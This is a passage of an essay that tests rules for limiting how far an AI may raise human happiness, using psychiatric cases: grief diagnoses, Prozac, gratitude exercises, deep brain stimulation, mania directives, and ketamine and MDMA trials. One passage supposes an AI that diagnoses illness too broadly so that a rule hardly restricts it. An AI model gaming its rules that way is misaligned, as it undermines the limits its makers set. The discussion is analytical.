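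Boorse suggests keeping the concept of disease value-free and adding whatever condition a given practical purpose requires, as in "harmful disease" or "disease that insurance should cover". For an AI, the added condition would be something like "disease that it is right to treat by changing desires". That limit is sensible, but the concept of disease can't determine when such treatment is right, and the rule was supposed to save the AI from having to make that kind of judgment.

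### Grief

The manual has also moved the other way and brought more sadness within the reach of treatment. Until 2013, American psychiatrists did not normally diagnose major depression in someone who had lost a loved one within the past two months, unless the symptoms were especially severe. The fifth edition of the manual removed this bereavement exclusion. In 2022 a revision added prolonged grief disorder. For adults, the diagnosis requires that the death happened at least a year ago and that the person still longs for the dead, or thinks about them constantly, on most days, along with other symptoms. The World Health Organization's classification requires only six months, so a widow grieving intensely after nine months might qualify for the diagnosis there but not under the American manual.

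*What is a mental disorder?* (Stein, Palk and Kendler, 2021) describes the dispute over removing the bereavement exclusion. Critics thought that removing it turned normal sorrow into a disease. Supporters of the removal wanted bereaved people who were truly depressed to get treatment. They also pointed out that the manual had never excluded depression that followed a romantic rejection or a serious medical illness, so a special exception for death was inconsistent. But that inconsistency could just as well be a reason to exclude sadness after a rejection too.

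On Wakefield's definition, suffering by itself is not a disorder, since ordinary troubles cause suffering too. *What are Mental Disorders?* notes that he has discussed prolonged grief disorder critically. On his view, a long and terrible grief is an illness only if the mechanism that normally lets grief subside has failed. Nobody can inspect that mechanism directly. Stein and colleagues accept that clinicians have to infer dysfunction from signs such as how severe and long-lasting the symptoms are, so clinicians still have to decide how much grief is too much. After working through cases from aging to racism, Stein and colleagues found no specific criteria for deciding which new diagnoses to accept, and they recommend practical judgment.

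They reject the illness rule in one respect. They regard sadness after a parent's death as appropriate, not as dysfunction, yet they think clinicians may still be useful in relieving it. Most people would agree, and would expect the same of friends and priests. An AI bound by the rule could not comfort a man whose mother had died last week unless he met the criteria for a disorder.

### Better than well

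Antidepressants brought the problem to wide public attention. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who took the SSRI fluoxetine for depression and felt "better than well", with more confidence and ease than they had ever had. His best-known example was a woman he called Tess, who had looked after her siblings through a hard childhood and become a capable manager with an unhappy private life. On the drug, her depression lifted, and she also stopped pursuing men who treated her badly, found new friends, and became calmer in negotiations at work.

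Tess later came off the drug. After some months she returned and told Kramer she was no longer herself. She was not clearly depressed, but she faced another round of negotiations and wanted the steadiness the drug had given her. Kramer admitted that he could justify a new prescription by supposing she was sliding back into depression, but that he would really be treating her sensitivity and low self-esteem. He prescribed it anyway, though he was uneasy about this sort of use, which he called cosmetic psychopharmacology.

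Under a strict illness rule, Tess could take the drug only until she recovered, even though she and the drug would be the same afterward. In practice, a doctor would find a diagnosis that let her keep taking it, as Kramer could have done. An AI that wanted to help patients like Tess would have the same incentive to diagnose illness too broadly, and if its makers also let it make the diagnoses, the rule would hardly restrict it.

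Kramer's book collects stories from his own practice, so it can't show how often people become better than well or whether the drug was responsible. Some patients' confidence may simply have been how they felt without depression. This makes the rule hard to apply, because Mayberg's zero is easy to identify only for someone who remembers being well, and Tess had been low for so long that she had no earlier period of being well to return to.

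### Exercises for people who are not ill

The rule works least well for people who have no diagnosis and want to be happier by harmless means. Positive psychology, a movement that the American psychologist Martin Seligman launched in the late 1990s, studies what makes ordinary lives go well, and its researchers have devised short exercises that anyone can do at home. In one, called three good things, a person spends a week writing down each evening three things that went well that day, even things as small as a good lunch. The person also writes why each one happened. This matters because a reason such as "my sister rang because I had told her I was worried" directs attention to a cause that may still be there tomorrow.

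For the gratitude visit, a person thinks of someone who was especially kind to them but whom they never properly thanked. They write a letter saying what that person did and what difference it made, then deliver it in person, usually reading it aloud. For the strengths exercise, a person fills out an online questionnaire about traits such as curiosity, fairness and humor, receives a list of their top five strengths, and uses one of them in a new way every day for a week. Someone high in curiosity might walk home through an unfamiliar neighborhood one day and ask a colleague about her childhood the next.

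Seligman and colleagues (2005), in *Positive Psychology Progress*, randomly assigned website visitors to one of these exercises or to a comparison task, writing about early memories every night for a week. The gratitude visit produced the largest immediate gain in happiness, but the gain faded within months. Three good things and the daily use of strengths worked more slowly, and people who did them were still happier and less depressed than the comparison group at the last follow-up. Those who continued their exercise after the week ended gained the most. But the participants were looking for ways to be happier, so they may have been unusually willing to believe the exercises would work.

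Later work suggested that the gains were smaller. *Enhancing Well-Being and Alleviating Depressive Symptoms With Positive Psychology Interventions* (Sin and Lyubomirsky, 2009) pooled the trials then available and found moderate improvements in both well-being and depression. *Meta-Analyses of Positive Psychology Interventions* (White, Uttl and Holder, 2019) reanalyzed the same trials. Small trials produce erratic results, and researchers are more likely to publish the impressive ones, so an uncorrected average is too high. After correcting for this, the reanalysis found only a small gain in well-being. The effect on depression depended on whether a few extreme results were included, and was usually not statistically significant.

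Folk and Dunn (2023) used even stricter criteria to review the happiness advice most common in the media. They counted only experiments that had enough participants to detect a realistic effect and had registered their plans in advance, so that researchers couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the results. Few studies qualified. Expressing gratitude was among the better-supported strategies, but mainly for a short lift in mood. Choi and colleagues (2025) later pooled gratitude experiments from many countries and again found a small average benefit.

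The cause of the benefit is also uncertain. In *Do Positive Psychology Exercises Work?*, Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews (2012) repeated part of Seligman's experiment and added a group who wrote about happy early memories. This group did about as well as those doing the positive psychology exercises. Perhaps any regular attention to good things helps, or perhaps people who expect to feel better report that they do.

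A gratitude diary raises happiness only a little, but the illness rule makes no exception for weak methods. The diary is meant to lift the mood of people who aren't ill, so an AI that suggested one to a healthy user would break the rule. The rule would also deprive people of more as the method improved, for example if an AI that knew someone well could choose the exercise that suited them and turn a small gain into a large one.

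### The diary and the electrode

A defender of the rule might say that the AI only suggests the diary, and that the person changes their own mood by writing it. This is a good reply, but it replaces illness as the test with two others, which are who does the work and whether the good feeling comes from noticing real events. The diary passes both, as would much else that friends do for one another. The first test alone would also let a healthy person raise their mood with a button that the AI had merely recommended, so the rule would need the second test to exclude the button.

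A narrower version would restrict only direct action on the brain, allowing electrodes and drugs only to treat disease. It permits the diary and comfort for the bereaved, and it forbids the pleasure electrode in a healthy person. Researchers who build stimulators seem to agree about the electrode. In interviews for *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, 70 percent of 23 researchers expected enhancement with such devices to become feasible eventually, and all of them thought it should not happen yet. Their worries included safety, which better devices might resolve. The illness rule would still forbid the electrode in a healthy person however safe it became, and it would also forbid Tess's second prescription.

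The narrower rule protects people only while they have no diagnosis, and Nautilus cites estimates that a quarter of people have depression at some time in their lives. For OCD, the requirement that a change treat the disease still restrains the AI, because reducing compulsions is different from raising happiness. Denys hopes to build a stimulator that detects the brain signals preceding an obsession and blocks them without anyone adjusting it. "We will remove the clinician and the patient," he told MDedge. Such a device would treat OCD without aiming to raise happiness.

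In depression the illness and the mood are much harder to separate. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the reward system in depressed patients, told Frank that the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom and the others follow from it. If he is right, an electrode that gives pleasure treats the disease directly. Mayberg thinks instead that depression is an active mental pain that doctors should remove, and she expects that patients with electrodes in the reward system would demand more and more current. Under the illness rule, whether an AI could wirehead a depressed person would depend on which of them is right.

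A diagnosis may do little to limit how far treatment raises a patient's happiness, as a German case shows. The patient, a 33-year-old man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder, already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens that had helped his symptoms. According to Nautilus, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tested settings from 1 to 5 volts after a battery change, while the patient rated his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 2 volts he rated his happiness 3 and his anxiety 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was too much, and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which put him near normal on both scales. The next day he asked to be a little happier, and Synofzik refused.

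Synofzik wanted to leave room for natural swings in mood, and he doubted that the benefits of a higher setting outweighed its drawbacks. The illness rule alone would not have given him a reason to refuse, because the man had an anxiety disorder and the setting at which he rated his happiness 10 also abolished his anxiety.

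## Mania, hypomania and the question of how much good feeling is too much

Synofzik's refusal fits the second candidate rule better. Under this rule, the AI may raise a person's mood only up to a certain level, whether or not the person is ill. The rule needs a specific level, and psychiatry is an obvious place to look for one, because psychiatrists already treat people whose mood is too high.

The rule restricts only what the AI does, so it doesn't require the AI to calm someone whose mood has risen by itself. Whether anyone may do that against the person's wishes is a separate question. Some people with bipolar disorder have decided in advance whether others may do it to them.

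### Mania and hypomania

The American Psychiatric Association's manual uses the same list of symptoms for mania and hypomania. The person's mood is abnormally high, expansive or irritable, and their energy or activity rises with it. They also have at least three of the following seven symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable: inflated self-esteem, less need for sleep, unusual talkativeness, racing thoughts, distractibility, increased purposeful or restless activity, and risky behavior such as spending sprees.

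Hypomania must last at least four days and be a clear change that other people can notice. Mania must last at least a week, unless the person needs to go to hospital sooner. An episode is mania if it severely disrupts work or relationships, requires a hospital stay or includes psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, such as delusions).

How good an episode feels does not determine whether it is mania or hypomania. Two people might feel equally elated for eight days, but if one keeps her job and her friends while the other empties her savings and ends up in hospital, the first has hypomania and the second has mania. An episode need not feel good, since an irritable mood also qualifies. The manual therefore sets no limit on happiness that an AI's makers could copy.

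### What people value in their highs

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or hypomania, usually along with severe depressions. Kay Redfield Jamison, an American clinical psychologist who studies the illness and has it herself, wrote in her memoir *An Unquiet Mind* (1995) that when she was high, ideas came quickly, her shyness vanished and she felt sure of captivating people. Then the ideas came too quickly, and confusion and fear took over. During one episode she stocked up on snakebite kits. She still resisted lithium, the standard drug for preventing episodes, for years after she began it, because she had come to depend on the highs and because her dose made her sick and made it hard to read. When she stopped the drug, mania returned, followed by a long depression in which she tried to kill herself.

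*Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) quotes her later description of mania as "intoxicating enough to be dangerous, original enough to be valuable". The review combines 13 studies with 610 participants with the disorder. Some loved the feeling itself, which one compared to MDMA. Others valued sharper senses, energy, confidence, ease with other people, productivity and creativity. Some prized their heightened perceptions even when they knew these were psychotic.

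A ceiling on mood would therefore deprive people of more than pleasure, if the other benefits are real. That is uncertain because the evidence is mostly people's memories of a state whose symptoms include an inflated view of oneself. The review also left out people who saw nothing good in their highs, so it can't show how common positive views of them are. Luksaite and colleagues cite an estimate that 25 to 30 percent of people with bipolar disorder are ambivalent about mania. In one survey they include, 73 percent of 103 people said they would permanently remove their bipolar disorder if they could.

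In one of the smallest studies in the review, four people in England compared being high with being happy. They described being high as exciting but chaotic and disruptive to their relationships, and happiness as peaceful, with a sense of self-acceptance and closeness to others. If they are right, mania is not simply a large amount of happiness, and a ceiling on a single 1-to-10 scale would miss the difference.

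### Why people stop taking lithium

Missing the highs is a famous reason for stopping lithium but, on the available records, not a leading one. Öhlund, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder*, went through the medical files of 873 patients in northern Sweden. More than half had stopped lithium at least once, meaning to stop for good. The researchers found the reasons for 561 of these decisions, many of which had more than one:

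| Reason in the file | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Any adverse effect | 62% |
| Diarrhea | 13% |
| Tremor | 11% |
| The drug did not work, or seemed not to | 21% |
| Patient refused medication | 6.1% |
| Emotional blunting | 5.5% |
| Patient felt well | 4.6% |

The study has no category for missing the highs. Even if that was the real motive behind every decision attributed to the last three reasons, it would account for at most 16 percent of the decisions. But patients may not tell their doctors that they want the highs back, and the files contain only what doctors wrote down.

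A London study, *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times*, found a different pattern in a different group, 123 people who had stopped the drug at least three times. Psychiatric reasons, such as feeling well, disputing the diagnosis or suspected lack of insight, accounted for 72 to 77 percent of decisions to stop, and physical side effects for 20 to 26 percent. But these people were only 123 of 2,888 patients, and a return of the illness was the reason for more than four in five restarts.

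Jamison advises clinicians to ask patients about their highs. According to AJMC, an American health-care journal, she thinks doctors should not romanticize the euphoria but must acknowledge it for patients to feel taken seriously. Luksaite and colleagues mention a relapse-prevention therapy group in which only one of ten members wanted to stop having mania.

### Directives that bind the writer

Some people who fear their own mania write a self-binding directive while they are well, telling clinicians to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

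The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) explains how it works. Someone must first check that the writer has decision-making capacity, which is roughly the ability to understand and weigh the choice. The directive must state the signs that bring it into effect, the treatment, how long treatment may last and how long the directive is valid. It must also name a contact person. When the signs appear and the person refuses treatment, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorize treatment. Canceling a directive requires the same steps as making one, so a person who has lost capacity can't cancel it.

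A self-binding directive names signs of an episode, such as three nights without sleep or a sudden plan to sell the house, rather than a level of happiness, so treatment can begin early. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), one Dutch patient said that without a directive doctors could not admit them, because their episodes never became dangerous enough to meet the usual legal test. A policy expert said that for some people, having the directive was enough to keep them in treatment voluntarily. The study included only seven patients, whom the researchers reached through clinicians, and very few people in the Netherlands have a directive.

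In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report on a survey of 932 people with the illness, 77 percent of whom favored such directives. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 percent were in favor, and nine in ten of these supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One respondent who already had such an arrangement said, "It gives back the power to me."

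These figures probably overstate the support. Only 5.6 percent of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey. The question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It was about whether clinicians should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, and it did not mention force.

Most countries give such documents less weight. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of German views, notes that German law does not explicitly provide for them. Germans can, however, refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal even if the person is later in hospital involuntarily. In Switzerland, doctors treating an involuntary patient need only take an advance directive into account. In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for "advance choice documents", which apply when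 the writer lacks capacity. Clinicians will have to consider them but need not follow them, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). The Act became law in December 2025, and the College expects it may take ten years to come fully into force.

Critics object that a directive may force treatment on someone still competent to refuse it, and *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. One reply is to wait until the patient loses capacity, as most people in the British survey seem to have assumed clinicians would. Researchers at King's College London recommend trying such directives, with an assessment of capacity and an independent review. But waiting gives up part of the benefit, since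 the Dutch patient wanted help before losing capacity.

A psychiatrist or relative may also pressure someone into signing a directive, so the philosopher Matthé Scholten recommends having a neutral party present while the person writes it (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). Directives can also go out of date, which is why Dutch law requires an expiry date.

The most fundamental objection is that the manic person's wishes count too. A United Nations committee on disability rights wants to abolish involuntary treatment, and some of the survey's respondents agreed that what they want during an episode is valid. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, argue that advance instructions should be able to override current preferences. Gergel and colleagues add that the committee supports planning ahead. The case for following the earlier wishes is strong when someone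 regularly recovers, regrets what they did and asks to be helped next time.

The case for treating mania is weaker when someone still values the episodes after recovering. One respondent enjoyed being manic and got important things done, and feared that a psychiatrist would press for treatment of mania as well as depression. The argument for advance directives supports this person's right to leave the highs untreated as much as it supports other patients' right to have theirs stopped.

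### A little happier

Synofzik's patient was not manic, so his case tests limits on good feeling without that complication. At 1 volt he rated his happiness at about 2 out of 10 and his anxiety at 8, and both ratings improved as the voltage rose to 4. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy he could barely control, and his anxiety returned. His discomfort therefore set a limit, but only above the setting where he felt best. The compromise of 3 volts also made the battery, which cost $5,000, last longer.

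Synofzik refused to make the patient a little happier, explaining that good events should still be able to feel good. The patient gave in and went home. Nautilus reports that he soon stopped coming for checkups and disappeared, so nobody knows whether he found a doctor who would do what he asked.

Synofzik and his co-authors defended the refusal by comparing the stimulator to a pacemaker, which patients do not set for themselves. Frank replies that few patients understand heart rhythms but everybody is an expert on their own mood. The comparison is also weak because a cardiologist can tell whether a heart is pumping enough blood without asking the patient, but there is no similar measurement of the right amount of happiness.

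He also made his request at the 3-volt setting, when he was near normal on both scales, so there was less reason to think euphoria had impaired his judgment. If a well person's wishes deserve the authority that self-binding directives give them, his request deserved it too. His memory of 4 volts the day before may have influenced him, but memories influence most of what people ask for.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) finds no convincing intrinsic objection to raising happiness by DBS, even in healthy people. It objects instead that nobody has shown this to be beneficial, that it can cause severe harm, and that it costs too much. Nautilus puts the price at $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. The paper also argues that the benefit is a matter of degree, because turning up the current can change healthy enjoyment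 into hypomania or mania. Doctors should therefore examine what a setting does to each part of a particular person's life.

Such a ceiling is provisional. Better evidence, safer devices and lower prices would raise it, and an AI might supply all three.

### Removing pain or restoring pleasure

Helen Mayberg's treatment for depression seems to limit how good a patient can feel. She stimulates area 25, a small region near the base of the brain that is overactive in depression, to quiet it. Her first patient, in 2003, felt nothing until the team reached the second contact on the electrode. The patient then reported a sudden calm, like the first green shoots after too long a winter, which vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg compares the treatment to taking a foot off the brake, and says that the lasting improvement came gradually and had nothing to do with euphoria. One patient with a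 past drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her that no further effect was coming.

Treatment that only removes pain has a natural end, when no pain is left. Schläpfer (spelled Schlaepfer in his papers) aims instead to restore the capacity for pleasure, and pleasure has no such obvious stopping point. Mayberg accepts that an electrode in the reward system might help people who can't enjoy anything, but she doubts that people without mental pain are depressed. She also worries that patients will keep wanting more. Schläpfer replies that he has never seen hypomania in patients he stimulates in the medial forebrain bundle. Too much current there makes them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee.

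Trials haven't settled the dispute. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) lists a study in which 12 of 20 patients responded to stimulation of area 25 within six months, and another in which 6 of 7 responded to stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. Both studies were small and had no comparison group, and Schlaepfer and Coenen ran the second. A larger controlled trial of stimulation at a third site failed to match the promising early results.

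The two approaches may differ less on the ceiling than they seem to. Relief from long pain feels very good, as Mayberg's first patient found, and someone reading only a mood rating could not tell whether the current had removed something bad or added something good. Synofzik's patient got relief from his device at one setting and a high at another.

### Three places to put the ceiling

The simplest rule would limit good feeling to the top of the normal range. It would permit antidepressants, therapy and the 3-volt setting but forbid the 4-volt one. But the rule has to specify whose range is normal. If it is the population's range, a naturally cheerful woman who became depressed might be treated only until she reached the average, and would still feel that something was missing. If it is each person's own range, the limit is lowest for people who have been miserable all their lives, like Kramer's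 patient Tess.

Ordinary joys also go above the normal range. People sometimes rate their wedding day at 10, so an AI that helped to arrange the wedding would have pushed them over the limit. Its makers could apply the limit only to moods that last, but the rule would still allow a milder form of wireheading, in which an electric current held someone at the top of the normal range for life, whatever happened to them.

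A second possible rule allows any level of good feeling that still lets the person function. This matches how psychiatrists separate hypomania from mania and comes close to what Synofzik and his co-authors recommend. The rule would have stopped the woman with the thalamic electrode, who neglected herself and her family, but it would let people keep the benefits of hypomania that they value.

But the damage that good feeling causes often becomes visible only afterward. Beeker and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a common site for treating tremor and stiffness, develop hypomania. A 72-year-old in one report bought a new car, although his disability had prevented him from driving for years. A 45-year-old man with no criminal record broke into a parked car in a crowded street and could not explain why. Parkinson's disease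 and its drugs can cause similar behavior, so the electrical stimulation may not be the only cause. Neither man seems to have recognized the problem in time, and an AI that relied on their reports would not have recognized it either.

How well a person functions also depends on what he has to do. A man in constant bliss who forgets to work, cook and pay his bills is badly impaired today. If an AI earned his income, fed him and answered his letters, he would no longer be impaired, though his state of mind would be the same. A limit on good feeling set by impairment would therefore rise as the AI did more for him.

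The remaining version follows Synofzik's advice to his patient and sets the ceiling at the highest level that still lets mood rise and fall. Good news can't raise the mood of someone whose happiness is already 10 out of 10, and if the current holds them there, bad news can't lower it. This version directly forbids the pleasure electrode. It also permits treatment for depression, because depression often fixes mood at the low end. Schläpfer's old professor taught him to ask depressed patients what gave them pleasure, because they would answer "nothing".

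A rule that requires only that moods change also explains part of what is wrong with euphoric mania. Luksaite and colleagues describe a theory that people with bipolar disorder have positive emotions that persist even where they are out of place, so an elated man may laugh through a funeral. But the rule would allow irritable mania, in which moods can swing wildly and still wreck a life.

A rule that only requires mood to be free to move hardly limits how high the average mood can be. Pearce's proposal for gradients of wellbeing would satisfy it however high the average went. An AI could also satisfy it with an electrical current that rose and fell at random, giving the person good and bad days unrelated to anything that happened to them. To forbid that, the rule would have to require that moods change because of events.

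## Antidepressants that cause euphoria

Drugs such as cocaine and heroin can lift a person's mood regardless of what is happening in their life, and the third candidate rule forbids an AI from producing highs of that kind. Intoxication is an altered state that lasts only while a drug is active in the brain.

A strict reading of the rule forbids any treatment that causes such a state. It would rule out esketamine, a nasal spray that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019 for depression that other drugs had not relieved, because many patients feel detached from their bodies for an hour or two after a dose. A looser reading permits a high as a side effect, as long as the high is not how the treatment works. That is closer to medical practice, but applying it requires knowing whether the high caused a patient's recovery or only came before it.

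### Drugs that made patients cheerful

Doctors have often noticed that a drug made people feel good before anyone called it an antidepressant. In the nineteenth century some of them gave opium to melancholic patients, raising the dose gradually and then tapering it. In the late 1930s the drug company Smith, Kline & French promoted amphetamine, a stimulant, for mild depression, and the Boston psychiatrist Abraham Myerson recommended it for people who had lost the ability to enjoy things. It improved mood and energy within hours. Many people came to take it for this effect and needed larger doses to get it.

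Iproniazid was first used to treat tuberculosis. In 1952 patients who took it at Sea View Hospital in New York became lively and sociable, and the press ran pictures of them dancing on the wards. Some of their joy may have been a reasonable response to surviving a deadly disease. But the psychiatrist Nathan Kline and his colleagues tried the drug on psychiatric patients, and in 1957 they reported that many became less depressed. Doctors later stopped prescribing it because it could damage the liver.

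### Correcting an abnormality or creating a state

Iproniazid slows the breakdown of serotonin and related chemical messengers. Researchers inferred from the effects of drugs like it that depressed people have too little of these messengers. Moncrieff and Cohen (2006), in *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?*, call this reasoning circular and contrast two accounts of what psychiatric drugs do. On the disease-centered account, a drug corrects an abnormality that causes the symptoms, as insulin does in diabetes. On the drug-centered account, a drug creates an abnormal state that may happen to help. For example, alcohol can relieve social phobia, but that doesn't mean a lack of alcohol causes it.

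Moncrieff and Cohen draw part of their evidence from the Hamilton depression scale. Its items on sleep, anxiety and agitation can add up to 16 points, and a total of 19 to 22 counts as severe depression. Antidepressants lower scores by about two points more than placebo on average, so a drug that only made people drowsy could produce the whole difference. Moncrieff and Cohen also cite trials in which sedatives, opiates and stimulants did about as well as antidepressants.

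Moncrieff restated the case in *Against the stream* (2018). Jauhar and Young replied in *Ideology over evidence?* (2018), accusing her of putting ideology first and citing a fuller review in which the class of drugs that includes iproniazid was clearly more effective than placebo. In *Author's reply* (2018), Moncrieff said that researchers assume drugs act on the mechanism of the illness, and so ignore how drugs alter normal functioning. Each side only partly addresses the other's argument. A drug that created a useful state would also be more effective than placebo, so the trials that Jauhar and Young cite cannot be used to decide between the two accounts.

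Studies of healthy volunteers might help show whether antidepressants treat an illness or simply raise mood. Ordinary antidepressants do not seem to cheer up people who are well, which suggests that they work only by acting on an illness. Moncrieff and Cohen accept the finding but conclude instead that these drugs do not specifically raise anyone's mood.

If the drug-centered account is right, most psychiatric drugs work by altering a person's state, which is a problem for even the looser reading of the rule. But a treatment doesn't have to correct an abnormality, as painkillers show. Moncrieff and Cohen themselves think sedation can briefly help someone in acute distress. They also propose a more practical way to recognize a mere euphoriant. People develop tolerance to it, so their good mood fades unless the dose goes up, and their mood drops when they stop. In 2006 they found no compelling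 evidence that any drug lifted mood for long.

### When ketamine's effects arrive

Ketamine is an anesthetic and a party drug, and since around 2000 psychiatrists have tested it as a treatment for depression. They typically infuse half a milligram per kilogram of body weight over 40 minutes. During the infusion many patients feel detached from their bodies or surroundings, which psychiatrists call dissociation, and some feel elated. Both effects mostly pass within a couple of hours. The relief from depression peaks about 24 hours after the infusion (Jelen, Lythgoe and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of naltrexone pretreatment on ketamine-induced glutamatergic activity and symptoms of depression*). After a single infusion, it usually disappears within days.

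Amphetamine lifts mood most while the drug is active, whereas ketamine's benefit is delayed, which suggests that the benefit comes from something the drug sets off. One hypothesis is that ketamine blocks receptors on cells that normally restrain other nerve cells. The unrestrained cells then release a surge of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, which starts a chain of signals that ends in new connections between cells. The dissociation would then be a by-product. However, an extraordinary experience can leave a person hopeful for days, so the delay alone doesn't prove that the high is irrelevant. Researchers who compared the strength of dissociation with later improvement found a link in some groups of patients and none in others.

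In 2018 Nolan Williams and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate ketamine's effects using naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which heroin and morphine act. Patients whose depression had resisted treatment received ketamine twice, once after naltrexone and once after a placebo. Naltrexone greatly weakened the antidepressant effect but did not change the dissociation, so dissociation alone was not enough to relieve depression. The result also raised the awkward possibility that ketamine relieves depression in somewhat the way opium did.

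*Ketamine*, a review of the drug's two mirror-image forms, points out that only 12 people completed both sessions of the experiment, and only seven of them had responded to ketamine without naltrexone. Nobody received a placebo infusion, and naltrexone may simply have made people feel unwell. A report on five depressed patients who also had alcohol problems found that naltrexone made no difference.

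Jelen and colleagues repeated the experiment in London with 26 patients. One day after ketamine, scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, on which a clinician rates depression from 0 to 60, had fallen by 14.7 points with the placebo pill and 10.5 points with naltrexone. So blocking the receptors removed less than a third of the improvement. On the patients' own ratings of their depression, the difference was not statistically significant. Dissociation was almost identical in the two sessions.

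Even if ketamine's benefit depends on opioid receptors, that would not make it a drug high, because these receptors also contribute to ordinary enjoyment. Buchel and colleagues found that a blocker similar to naltrexone made erotic pictures less pleasant. Naltrexone may therefore have interfered with patients' recovering capacity for pleasure. Jelen and colleagues looked for this effect by asking patients how much they enjoyed everyday things or looked forward to them. The scores improved a little on the day after ketamine, and naltrexone did not significantly change that improvement.

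### Functional unblinding

Functional unblinding, in which a drug's noticeable effects reveal who received it, makes it hard to tell whether ketamine treats depression. A patient who feels detached from their body expects to improve and reports that they have, while one who feels nothing is disappointed. The clinician who scores them may also notice who seemed drugged. The two groups' scores then differ even if ketamine does nothing for depression. The problem is worse for a drug that causes euphoria, because the effect that reveals the treatment is itself a better mood.

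Researchers try to limit the problem by giving the comparison group a drug they can feel, which in ketamine trials is usually the sedative midazolam. *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression* (Jelovac, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled effect size of 1.8 for trials that compared ketamine with salt water and 0.7 for trials that compared it with midazolam, so the apparent benefit was less than half as large when the comparison group also felt something. Patients may still be able to tell which drug they received, because midazolam feels different from ketamine, as Astral Codex Ten's *Does Anaesthesia Prove Ketamine Placebo?* explains.

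In 2023, Theresa Lii and her colleagues at Stanford found a better way to hide which treatment patients received. They gave ketamine or a placebo to 40 adults with major depression who were under anesthesia for routine surgery. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that ketamine did no better than placebo on depression ratings over the next three days. Both groups improved, and Information for Practice's *Placebo's role in the rapid antidepressant effect* (2023) describes high rates of rapid response under anesthesia.

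The most obvious explanation is that ketamine works through expectation, and that patients in both groups had high expectations. The result also fits the idea that ketamine helps only people who are awake to experience it. In that case the altered state would be the treatment, and even the looser reading of the rule would forbid it. The anesthetics may also have blocked ketamine's action or relieved depression themselves. Forty patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

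### Ketamine against midazolam

Jelovac and colleagues ran the KARMA-Dep 2 trial at a psychiatric hospital in Dublin, with patients who had moderate to severe depression and stayed on their usual treatment. The analysis covered 62 people, who received up to eight infusions of ketamine or midazolam. Ketamine produced more dissociation and more elated mood during the infusions. A day after the last infusion, the ketamine group's depression scores were 3.2 points lower on a 60-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients' own ratings did not differ between the groups. Six months later, the two groups had improved by similar amounts.

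The researchers asked patients and the clinicians who rated them to guess which drug each patient had received:

| Who guessed, and the drug given | Correct after first infusion | Correct at end of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, for ketamine | 91% | 91% |
| Clinicians, for midazolam | 87% | 97% |
| Patients, for ketamine | 78% | 78% |
| Patients, for midazolam | 46% | 60% |

Such guesses would normally bias a trial in the drug's favor, so unblinding can't explain ketamine's poor result here. But the trial does not prove that ketamine is useless. It fell short of its target of at least 82 patients, and the true advantage could have been anywhere from slightly negative to a worthwhile 8.5 points. Midazolam may also calm anxious people, and good hospital care leaves less room for any extra drug to help. Still, the elation during the infusions brought no clear benefit afterward.

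Regulators in many countries have approved esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms. American patients take it at a certified clinic, where staff watch them for at least two hours. Ordinary ketamine is approved in the United States as an anesthetic but not as an antidepressant, though doctors may still prescribe it for depression. Jelovac and colleagues report that 28 percent of Americans who received ketamine in 2022 had a billing diagnosis of depression.

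### MDMA and welcome side effects

MDMA, the party drug ecstasy, makes people feel warm and trusting for several hours. Lykos Therapeutics tested it in three sessions, alongside psychotherapy, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Lykos' MDMA-Assisted PTSD Therapy After Negative Adcomm* reports that in the company's second large trial, scores on a standard PTSD scale fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo. FDA advisers nevertheless voted 10 to 1 against the treatment, and the agency refused to approve it in August 2024.

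The FDA (2025) objected in its refusal letter, which it later made public, that Lykos had trained its staff not to record positive or favorable effects as adverse events. The agency wanted every euphoric experience recorded, whether or not the patient welcomed it, because such experiences help show how likely people are to abuse the drug and how long it impairs them. Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025) calls this objection puzzling, since an adverse event is ordinarily something bad. But pleasure is the main reason people misuse drugs, so a safety record that leaves it out omits the best warning of misuse.

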